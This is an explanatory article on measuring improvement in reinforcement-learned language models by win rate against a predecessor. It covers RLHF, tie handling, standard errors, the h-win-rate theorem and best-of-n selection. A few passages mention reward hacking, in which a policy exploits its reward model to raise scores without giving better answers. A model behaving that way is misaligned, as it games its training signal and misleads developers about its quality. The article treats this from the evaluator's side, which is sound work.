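# Win rate against a predecessor as a measure of improvement in reinforcement-learned language models

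## What it means for a trained model to beat its predecessor

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. To test whether the model has improved, developers commonly compare its answers with those of its predecessor, the model from which that training started. For each prompt, a judge decides which of the two answers is better. The judge may be a person, a group of people or another language model. The new model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with each tie counted as half a win.

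Practitioners give win rate considerable weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, puts it first among the checks on whether reinforcement learning helped, and treats a win rate above 55% as a meaningful improvement and above 65% as a strong one. Companies also quote such figures to customers. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that users in early testing of its coding tool preferred the new model to Sonnet 4.5 roughly 70% of the time. In such announcements, "predecessor" means the previous product in the line, which may not be the model from which training started.

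### One round of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a rule that does this is called a policy, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses "language model" and "policy" interchangeably. The probability that policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ is written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Responses are drawn at random from these probabilities, so a policy can answer the same prompt well on one occasion and badly on the next, and any comparison of two policies compares random draws.

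Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train a policy on comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Developers first teach a model to answer questions by having it imitate good examples. This model is the predecessor, and a round of reinforcement learning then improves on it in three steps.

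The first step collects preferences. The predecessor writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they like better.

The second step turns these marks into a reward, a number for how good a response is. Nobody observes such a number directly, so developers need an assumption that links it to the choices people make. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards:

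$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Developers then fit a reward model, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes. This is usually a copy of the predecessor with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's in each pair.

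In the third step the policy itself changes. It starts as a copy of the predecessor, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{average score from the reward model} \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the new policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in a single round is normally the predecessor. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the new policy. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the new policy can move from the reference to raise its score. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model was trained on the predecessor's responses and is accurate only on responses like them, and without the penalty the policy may collapse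 onto a few high-scoring answers.

According to Lambert, leading models now go through many rounds of training, not all of which use a reward model. For mathematics and code, developers often base the reward on checking the answer. Each round has its own predecessor, so the question of whether the new policy beats the old one recurs every round.

### The definition, and why one half means no improvement

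Take a new policy $\pi$ and its predecessor $\pi_0$. Draw a prompt $x$, then draw one response from each policy, $y$ from $\pi$ and $y'$ from $\pi_0$, and put the pair to the judge. The verdict $v(x,y,y')$ is 1 if the judge prefers $y$, 0 if the judge prefers $y'$, and ½ for a tie. The win rate is the average verdict:

$$W(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, v(x,y,y') \,\big]$$

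Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define win rate in essentially this way, but use the probability that the judge prefers $y$ instead of a single verdict. Sriraman and Block derive the verdict from a true reward, meaning the quality one cares about. The response with the higher reward wins, and a tie counts as half a win.

A policy that training has left unchanged scores 50% against its predecessor. Both responses come from the same probabilities, so each is equally likely to beat the other. If that chance is $a$ and the chance of a tie is $t$, then $2a + t = 1$, and the win rate, which counts a tie as half a win, is $a + t/2 = ½$. The useful measure is therefore the distance from 50%, which is ten percentage points for a win rate of 60%.

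A policy's win rate against itself is one half for any judge whose choices don't depend on the order in which the answers are shown, even one who always picks the longer answer. Evaluators can ensure that order makes no difference by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

Counting each tie as half a win keeps 50% as the point of no improvement, and the treatment of ties can change the reported win rate substantially. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a policy after reinforcement learning with its base policy. By majority vote, human annotators gave the new policy 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses, and the rest were ties. On its own, 50.7% suggests that the two policies are about equal. The win rate is 71% if ties count as half and 85% if they are excluded.

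### What can lie behind 60%

Suppose there are only two prompts, equally common. One asks for an explanation of compound interest, and a policy can give a clear answer, a muddled one or a wrong one. The other asks for a letter of condolence, and a policy can write a warm one or a stiff one. The judge always prefers clear to muddled, muddled to wrong, and warm to stiff, and scores two responses of the same kind as a tie.

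| | Predecessor | Steady policy | Lopsided policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation: clear | 20% | 30% | 100% |
| Explanation: muddled | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Explanation: wrong | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Letter: warm | 50% | 70% | 10% |
| Letter: stiff | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| **Win rate on the explanation** | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| **Win rate on the letter** | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| **Overall win rate** | 50% | 60% | 60% |

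For the explanation, each policy's win rate is calculated from how each kind of answer scores against the predecessor, with a tie counting as half a win. A clear answer beats the muddled and wrong answers, which the predecessor gives 80% of the time, and ties with the remaining 20%, so it scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Calculated the same way, a muddled answer scores 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3. The steady policy's win rate is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The lopsided policy always gives the clear answer, so its win rate is 0.9.

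Both policies beat the predecessor 60% of the time. The steady one is slightly better on every kind of prompt. The lopsided one writes much better explanations but worse letters, so the upgrade is a loss for people who mainly want letters. The overall win rate also depends on the mix of prompts. If three prompts in four asked for a letter, the steady policy would still score 60%, but the lopsided one would drop to 45% and count as worse than the predecessor, even though neither policy had changed.

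### Three other numbers that pass for the same thing

The most similar measure to a win rate over the predecessor is a win rate over a fixed outside model. AlpacaEval, which Lambert assigns to the early, chat-centred phase of evaluation, worked this way. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that every candidate answered the same 805 instructions, and a model judge compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. A win rate of one half therefore meant parity with GPT-4 Turbo, not a lack of improvement over the predecessor. Claude 3 Opus scored only 29.0%, but that was nearly double the 15.7% of the older Claude 2.1. On a test like this, the baseline for improvement is the predecessor's score against the same opponent.

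The opponent can also be a person. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models' work with that of human professionals in 44 occupations. Expert graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of cases. That figure counts ties as wins, so it is not a win rate in the sense used here. Patwardhan and colleagues add that stronger models could later replace the humans as the baseline, which would keep the test from saturating but would also change what every score means.

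The same model can be one policy's predecessor but not another's. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports results for several policies against a single small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. If ties count as half a win, its counts give a win rate of 67% for a policy that the paper's method trained directly from that model, and 81% for one that started from a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint. Only the 67% is a win rate over the predecessor, because the 81% includes whatever the earlier fine-tuning contributed. The paper cautions that scores against a shared reference do not determine how the trained policies would rank against each other.

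Expected reward is the average reward of a policy's responses, and it involves no opponent. Developers need to distinguish the average score from the reward model from the average true reward, since the term can mean either. The reward-model score is easy to compute and rises during training because training optimizes it, but developers want to know the true reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against judging a system only by the reward model used to train it, since training has taught the policy to exploit that score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats a rising reward-model score with a flat win rate as a sign of reward hacking, meaning higher scores without better answers.

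Even when the true reward is known, expected reward and win rate measure different things. Win rate measures how often the new response is better, while expected reward also takes into account by how much. In the two-prompt example, say a clear explanation is worth 3 points, a muddled one 2 and a wrong one 0, while a warm letter is worth 1 point and a stiff one 0. The predecessor then averages 0.75, the steady policy 1.10 and the lopsided policy 1.55. If a stiff letter instead does real harm and is worth −4, the judge's order of preference doesn't change, so both win rates stay at 60%. But the lopsided policy now averages −0.25, the same as the predecessor, while the steady policy averages 0.50.

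Accuracy is the last of the three, and here the measures do agree. Consider tasks with checkable answers, where a response is right or wrong and the judge cares about nothing else. Let the predecessor be right with probability $p$ on some prompt and the new policy with probability $q$. The new policy wins when it is right and the predecessor wrong, and the two tie when both are right or both wrong:

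$$W = q(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,qp + (1-q)(1-p)\,\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(q-p)$$

The relation still holds after averaging over prompts, so the win rate minus one half equals half the gain in accuracy. A policy that goes from 60% right to 80% right has a win rate of 60%. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, accuracy is also the expected reward. Win rate, accuracy and expected reward therefore rank policies identically against a given predecessor, as Sriraman and Block note for binary rewards in general. A strong predecessor limits the win rate a successor can reach. If the predecessor is 90% accurate, even a perfect successor can reach only 55%, where the handbook's "meaningful improvement" begins.

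Win rate and accuracy stop agreeing when the judge values things other than accuracy, or when the comparison uses different prompts from the accuracy test. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a case of both. OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 with strong benchmark results in coding and security work. When members of the public in Britain and the United States compared models blind, in conversations they chose themselves, the new models had estimated win rates of 33% to 43% against the older GPT-5.2 Chat. Fewer than 3% of the conversations in an earlier sample from the same leaderboard concerned technical help, so most raters never tested the skills that the benchmarks measured.

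### Three views of improvement

When a task has no right or wrong answers, someone has to choose how to measure improvement. Zhang and Ranganath argue for win rate because, in their view, preference comparisons alone support no other kind of measure. Others prefer expected reward, or utility, because the size of a gain or loss matters as well as its frequency. A third view holds that one opponent is too few and that the standard should be the von Neumann winner, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a policy that can expect to win at least half the time against any other. The dispute depends on what a measured win rate establishes after allowing for sampling error, when a gain in reward also raises the win rate, whether successive wins add up to overall progress given that preferences can be circular, and whether the judge's preference tracks quality.

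## How a win rate is measured and how much error it carries

The true win rate is an average over every prompt and every response the two policies might give. An evaluation uses only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, so a reported win rate is an estimate, and chance alone can put it several percentage points off.

### From prompts to a percentage

An evaluator begins with held-out prompts, which are prompts not used in training. A high win rate on training prompts might only show that the new policy has learned good answers to those prompts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* compared its 12,999 training prompts with those of five benchmarks and removed 27 that overlapped. It then took 50 prompts from each of three of these benchmarks and collected a small model's answers to all 150 before and after reinforcement learning.

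Each policy usually answers each prompt once, with the sampling settings that users will get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words) just to get steadier results. Lowering it makes the model give its most likely answers more often, so the evaluator would be measuring a different policy.

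The judge then compares the two answers without knowing which policy wrote which. A judge may also favour whichever answer comes first. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in one pair out of five, and the new policy's answer always comes first. Two identical policies would then produce a win rate of 60%, since the new policy wins all of that fifth and half of the rest. Randomising the order restores the 50%, but those pairs still carry no information about quality. A policy that would win 60% of pairs under a judge without this bias would therefore score 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%.

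In the 150-prompt comparison, model judges evaluated each pair of answers in both orders. If the two verdicts conflicted, the researchers recorded a tie. If one verdict was a win and the other a tie, they recorded a win, whereas averaging would have given three quarters of a win. Showing each pair twice still yields only 150 comparisons, because both verdicts concern the same two answers.

Running the predecessor against itself is an easy way to check the procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model. A win rate far from 50% suggests a fault, such as showing the answers in a fixed order. The test cannot detect a judge who prefers worse answers, because that judge would also produce a win rate of about 50%.

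### Ties can reverse a comparison

The human annotators whose majority verdict gave win rates of 71% and 85% were three non-experts. Four model judges assessed the same 150 pairs, and the two groups look quite different until ties enter the calculation:

| | Model majority | Human majority |
|---|---|---|
| New policy's wins / ties / losses | 95 / 35 / 20 | 76 / 61 / 13 |
| Wins as a share of all pairs | 63% | 51% |
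| Win rate, ties as half | 75% | 71% |
| Win rate, ties excluded | 83% | 85% |
| Win rate, ties as wins | 87% | 91% |

The model judges seem to favor the new policy much more than the people do if only wins count, but slightly less if ties are excluded. Most of this disagreement comes from how readily each group called a tie. When a tie counts as half a win, the new policy's win rate ranges from 70% to 74% across the four model judges and from 69% to 72% across the three people.

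A reader can calculate every version of the win rate in the table from the counts of wins, ties and losses, but can't tell which version a percentage reported alone is.

### The standard error near one half

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when the only source of error is the luck of the sample. For a win rate $W$ from $n$ independent comparisons, of which a share $t$ are ties, it is

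$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{W(1-W) - t/4}{n}}$$

With no ties and a win rate near one half, the numerator is about ¼, and the formula reduces to $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Detecting an improvement takes more data than the interval alone suggests. To avoid mistaking noise for progress, the evaluator accepts only results at least 1.96 standard errors above one half. If the true win rate sat exactly on that line, half of all tests would miss it. For 80% of tests to succeed, the true win rate must be a further 0.84 standard errors up, or 2.8 in total. Telling 52% from 50% therefore requires

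$$0.02 = 2.8 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \sqrt{n} = 70, \qquad n = 4{,}900$$

This is a special case of Miller's sample-size formula. The same calculation gives the following figures for other numbers of comparisons:

| Comparisons | Standard error | 95% margin | True win rate found in 80% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 | 64% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | ±4.9 | 57% |
| 999 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 | 54.4% |
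| 4,900 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 | 52% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats a 55% win rate as a meaningful improvement. If that rate comes from 100 comparisons, it is only one standard error above 50%, and two equal policies would produce a result that high about one time in six.

Counting each tie as half a win reduces the standard error, because a tie's score is midway between a loss and a win. The human majority's 71% win rate has a standard error of 2.6 points, whereas the formula without the tie term would give 3.7. The win rate is about eight standard errors above 50%, so 150 pairs were enough to show that people preferred the new policy, but too few to show that the model judges, at 75%, favored it more than people did.

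### A result indistinguishable from a draw

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model to make fewer false claims. To check whether its answers had become worse in other ways, they ran a blind comparison with the original model on 999 held-out prompts. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw each pair of answers in random order and had to choose the better one based on accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. The trained model won 508 times and the original 491 times.

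The win rate is 50.9%, about half a standard error above 50%. Two equal policies would produce a gap at least that wide in roughly 60% of such tests. Prasad and colleagues accordingly take the result as evidence that training did not harm general quality, rather than as a gain. The 95% interval, from about 48% to 54%, supports the slightly weaker conclusion that a large loss of quality is unlikely, though a small loss or a modest gain is still possible.

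The draw also doesn't rule out an effect of training. When Gemini checked individual claims with web search, it found about 17.5 unsupported claims per answer from the original model and 15.8 from the trained one. Each answer contained more than 60 checkable claims, and a drop of that size evidently had little effect on a judge comparing whole answers.

### Why a thousand verdicts can be worth 250

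The formula for the standard error assumes independent comparisons. Evaluators often break that assumption by drawing several answers to the same prompt, since new answers are easier to get than new prompts. Suppose they draw ten answers from each policy to a prompt about compound interest. If the new policy is good at explaining the subject, it will tend to win all ten comparisons, and the last nine will add little information.

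Suppose an evaluator uses 100 prompts and compares ten pairs of answers on each. Suppose also that the new policy's chance of winning varies evenly across prompts, from 0 on the worst to 1 on the best. The variance of a single verdict, ¼, then splits into 1/12 from differences between prompts and 1/6 from the luck of the draw on each prompt. Ten draws divide only the second part by ten:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1/12 + (1/6)/10}{100}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

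Treating the 1,000 verdicts as independent would understate the standard error at 1.6 points. The verdicts are only as informative as 250 comparisons on 250 different prompts, and even unlimited answers to the same 100 prompts could not bring the standard error below 2.9 points. The evaluator can correct for this by averaging the verdicts on each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages.

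Treating related prompts as independent also makes the standard error too small. Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. These tests measure accuracy, but the same calculation applies to win rates.

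Such mistakes appear to be common. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, warns that one model's scores on two tests can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true standard error on a nominal 400 comparisons would be 4 to 6 percentage points instead of 2.5.

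### One trained model, or the method that trained it

Even a precise win rate describes only one trained model. Training also involves chance, for example in which responses the policy samples, so running the same recipe again produces a different policy. Prasad and colleagues report results for three random seeds, the numbers that fix these chance events. When asked to reconsider false claims that a monitor had caught, the three trained policies corrected 20%, 13% and 17% of them.

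This variation between training runs matters a great deal when judging whether a training method works, but not when deciding whether to release one particular model. If a method's true win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single run tested on 10,000 comparisons estimates the method's average with a standard error of about 3 points, nearly all of it from differences between runs. Ten runs with 1,000 comparisons each reduce the standard error to 1.1 points with the same total number of comparisons.

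Choosing the best of several models adds a further error, which inflates the winner's score. If a developer tests 20 versions on separate sets of 400 comparisons, and all are equal to the predecessor, the top score will still average about 54.7%. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) deal with a similar problem, how to choose n in best-of-n, where a system draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. They calculate confidence bounds that hold for all candidate values of n at once, and fall back on the unmodified model unless the lower bound on improvement is above zero for at least one of them. A developer can also retest the winning version on fresh prompts.

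### Win rates that nobody observed

Some published win rates don't come from comparisons at all. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained five small models on three collections of text and scored the answers to 200 held-out prompts with a reward model. They then calculated each win rate from the averages and spreads of the scores:

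$$W \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{old}}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the rise in average score, each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one policy's scores, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For the model with the largest gain, $\Delta$ was 1.355 and the standard deviations were 3.48 and 4.14, which gives 59.9%.

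The formula is exact if both sets of scores follow a bell curve and are independent, and if the judge always picks the answer with the higher score. Independence is doubtful because both policies answer the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the same figures would give a win rate of 64%.

The error can be larger when scores don't follow a bell curve. Suppose the predecessor always scores 0, while the new policy scores −1 in 90% of cases and +19 in the other 10%. The new policy's average is 1 and its standard deviation is 6, so the formula gives a win rate of 57%, but the new policy would win only 10% of actual comparisons.

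The formula also puts the win rate above one half exactly when the average score rises, so it can't serve as an independent check on the reward, especially here, where the scores come from the reward model used in training. Haque and colleagues trained that model on artificial pairs in which the worse text was cut off mid-sentence, had its sentences shuffled or belonged to a different prompt. Their 59.9% therefore estimates how often the new policy would win when judged by a model trained to detect these faults. With both policies' scores for the same 200 prompts, they could have counted the wins directly, without assuming that the scores were normally distributed and independent.

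### AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule

A win rate between game-playing programs carries only sampling error, because the rules decide who won. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. After each round of training, the new version played the best version so far and had to win 55% of the games to replace it.

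In a match of 400 games, a 55% win rate is two standard errors above one half, so a new version no better than the old would pass a 55% threshold about 2% of the time. A threshold this strict also rejects many real but small gains. A version with a true win rate of 52% would pass only about one time in nine, and one with a true win rate of 55% would fail half the time.

AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, dropped the 55% rule. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest version to generate games. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, and *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as slightly stronger. Over 100 games, that score is only two standard errors above one half. The programs also differed in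 other ways, including their use of the Go board's symmetry, so the match can't show whether the 55% rule helped or hindered.

### Reading a developer's figure

Anthropic reported that early testers of a coding tool preferred Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 roughly 70% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since even with only 100 independent comparisons, 70% would be four standard errors above one half. It is harder to know whether the figure holds for later customers, whose tastes and tasks may differ from the testers'.

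The number of people can also matter more than the number of comparisons. If 50 testers make 20 choices each, and their individual preference rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 3.1 points. Treating the 1,000 choices as independent would give 1.4 points. Miller recommends publishing the number of questions with every score and, where questions come in groups, the number of groups. The equivalents for a win rate are the number of comparisons and the number of people who made them. Readers also need to know how many comparisons were ties and who chose the prompts.

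## The view that win rate is the right measure

Enough comparisons can establish a win rate to within a percentage point, but that precision doesn't show that win rate is the right measure. Those who think it is point out that preference data consist of prompts, pairs of responses and a judge's choices, with no observed rewards. They argue that a measure of improvement should therefore use only those choices.

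### Two conditions that only a win rate meets

Zhang and Ranganath turn this into a theorem. They consider every possible score $S(\pi, \pi_0)$ for a policy $\pi$ against an opponent $\pi_0$, with a given judge and set of prompts, and impose two conditions on the score.

Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, with a single prompt $x$, a policy that always answers $y$ and an opponent that always answers $y'$. Write $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ for the probability that the judge prefers $y$. The score must rise with that probability, so for some strictly increasing function $h$,

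$$S = h\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

Prevalence-consistency requires everything to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a policy behaves like $\pi_1$ in a share $a$ of cases and like $\pi_2$ in the rest, its score must be the matching average:

$$S(a\pi_1 + (1-a)\pi_2,\ \pi_0) = a\,S(\pi_1, \pi_0) + (1-a)\,S(\pi_2, \pi_0)$$

The same rule applies to a mixture of two sets of prompts and to a mixture of two opponents. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a score meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

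$$S(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, h\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big) \,\big]$$

They call this the h-win rate. With $h(p) = p$ it is the ordinary win rate.

The proof applies the averaging rule three times. Any set of prompts is a mixture of single prompts, so the rule splits the score into one part per prompt. On each prompt, the policy is a mixture of policies that always give the same response, so the rule splits the score again, and then once more for the opponent. The result is a weighted sum of cases with one prompt and two fixed responses. Preference-consistency fixes the value of each case at $h(P)$, which gives the formula. Conversely, any average of this form meets both conditions.

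Preference-consistency excludes scores that can rate a policy highly even though it always gives the answer the judge likes less. Prevalence-consistency excludes more scores, including ranking accuracy, which is the share of recorded pairs in which a policy assigns a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. A policy can rank thousands of these pairs correctly while almost never writing any of the responses in them. Prevalence-consistency also excludes the share of problems a policy solves in at least one of two attempts. A policy that is right half the time scores 75% on that measure, but the scores of a policy that is always right and one that is always wrong average 50%.

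Some of the exclusions are debatable. A hospital might want to judge a model by its performance on the prompts it handles worst, and a game theorist might want to judge it by its result against the toughest of several opponents. Neither score is a weighted average, so the conditions rule both out by definition.

The theorem also does not specify $h$, and different choices can give opposite results on whether training helped. Suppose the predecessor always gives the same answer. In nine cases out of ten, the new policy gives an answer that the judge prefers to the predecessor's answer 60% of the time. In the tenth case, it gives one that the judge prefers only 1% of the time. The ordinary win rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 1% = 54.1%, an improvement. If $h$ is instead the logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50%, the score is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095, a decline.

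The ordinary win rate has an advantage over most of its variants because an unchanged policy always scores one half. With $h(p) = p^2$, an unchanged policy would score 0.25 if the judge found all its responses equally good, and nearly 0.5 if the judge firmly preferred one response in almost every pair. A reader could not tell from such a score alone whether a policy had improved. The logit version also avoids this problem, since an unchanged policy always scores zero.

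### Expected reward as a win rate

The logit version is also the link to the rival view. Under the Bradley-Terry model, taking the logit of the judge's preference recovers the difference in reward, because the logit is the inverse of $\sigma$. Averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{logit} P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]$$

The last term is the predecessor's expected reward, which is the same for every candidate. Expected reward is therefore an h-win rate plus a constant. Developers who maximise expected reward are already maximising a win rate that gives extra weight to near-certain preferences. Raising the judge's preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the logit, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

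Measuring improvement by expected reward only works if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, which is a demanding assumption. If the judge prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model requires a preference for A over C of about 78%. When preferences are circular, no set of rewards can reproduce them, so there are no rewards to average, but the win rate is still well defined. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that evaluators can recover it from recorded comparisons without the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the records cover the relevant responses.

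Zhang and Ranganath show that under Bradley-Terry, every choice of $h$ has the same optimum, a policy that always gives the highest-reward response and has the highest attainable win rate against any opponent. The choice of $h$ would therefore not matter if training could reach that policy. Real training stops well short of it, partly because of the KL penalty, and different choices of $h$ favour different policies among those training can reach.

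### Squaring the reward

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, arrive at win rate by a different argument. They assume that a true reward exists and that the judge prefers one response to another exactly when its reward is higher. Comparisons then show only the order of the rewards. The average reward also depends on their scale, which no amount of preference data could determine. For example, if every reward is positive, squaring them all leaves every preference unchanged.

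In a hypothetical example, three policies respond to the same prompt. The predecessor's responses receive a reward of 4 in 80% of cases and 6 in the other 20%. An even policy always receives 5, and an uneven one receives 1 half the time and 8 the other half.

| | Predecessor | Even policy | Uneven policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Average squared reward | 20.0 | 25.0 | 32.5 |
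| Average square root of reward | 2.09 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| **Win rate over the predecessor** | 50% | 80% | 50% |

The even policy has the higher average on the original scale, but squaring the rewards gives the uneven one a much higher average. The scale can even determine whether a policy counts as an improvement. The uneven policy's average is slightly higher than the predecessor's on the original scale, but lower after taking square roots. The win rates are the same on all three scales because squaring and taking square roots keep the rewards in the same order, so the even policy's 5 still beats a 4 and loses to a 6.

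With a judge this consistent, the choice of $h$ also mostly doesn't matter. If there are no ties, every preference probability is 0 or 1, so any $h$ that is finite at 0 and 1 gives $h(0) + (h(1) - h(0))\,W$, where $W$ is the ordinary win rate. All such choices of $h$ rank policies identically.

The win rate is an average reward on a particular scale. Gui and colleagues replace each response's reward with the share of the predecessor's responses that it beats, and the average of these shares is the win rate. In the example, counting ties as half, a reward of 8 becomes 1, 5 becomes 0.8, 4 becomes 0.4 and 1 becomes 0. This scale is attractive because comparisons alone are enough to determine it, but it is specific to one predecessor, so the same response changes in value when the predecessor changes.

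The rescaling argument holds only if the judge's choices are perfectly consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response wins more often when its lead in reward is bigger, so squaring the rewards would change how often the judge picks each response. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, with unlimited comparisons of sequences of actions, choices with this kind of noise carry information about the size of reward differences, whereas perfectly consistent choices carry information only about which sequence has the higher reward.

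Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on seeing each pair compared enough times to know how often each side wins. Real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. The scale of a fitted reward therefore depends a good deal on the assumed formula. Even so, a developer who trusts Bradley-Terry enough to train a reward model with it can't consistently object that rewards have no scale.

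### How best-of-n went from suboptimal to optimal

The choice of measure can change which methods look good. The clearest example is best-of-n, in which a reward model picks one of n sampled responses to return. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judged it by the expected true reward of the response it returns and found it suboptimal in general. Sriraman and Block judged it by win rate over the policy that generates the samples and found it optimal up to a logarithmic factor, given a suitable n.

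The reversal comes partly from how each paper measures the reward model's error. Huang and colleagues use the squared error,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{sq}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $r^*$ the true reward. Sriraman and Block use the pairwise error,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi_0}\big[\,|v_{\hat r}(y,y') - v_{r^*}(y,y')|\,\big]$$

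where $v_r$ is the verdict (1, ½ or 0) of a judge who goes by $r$. Apart from ties, this is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order.

Either error can be small while the other is large. Doubling every score of a perfect reward model leaves the pairwise error at zero but creates a squared error that grows with the size of the rewards. Best-of-n would still return the same responses, which is why Sriraman and Block think squared error is the wrong measure for it. Now suppose one response in ten is excellent and the rest are nearly equal in quality. Small random errors in the scores add little to the squared error, but if they exceed the differences among the ordinary responses, the reward model misorders about 20% of all pairs.

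An example with a rare mistake shows why the two papers reach different conclusions. Suppose 99.9% of a policy's responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them perfectly. The other 0.1% are disasters with a true reward of −100, and the reward model gives them its top score. The reward model misorders only 0.2% of pairs.

| Draws (n) | Chance of returning a disaster | Win rate | Average true reward |
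|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 67% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 90% | −0.10 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 94% | −2.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90% | −8.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% | −63 |

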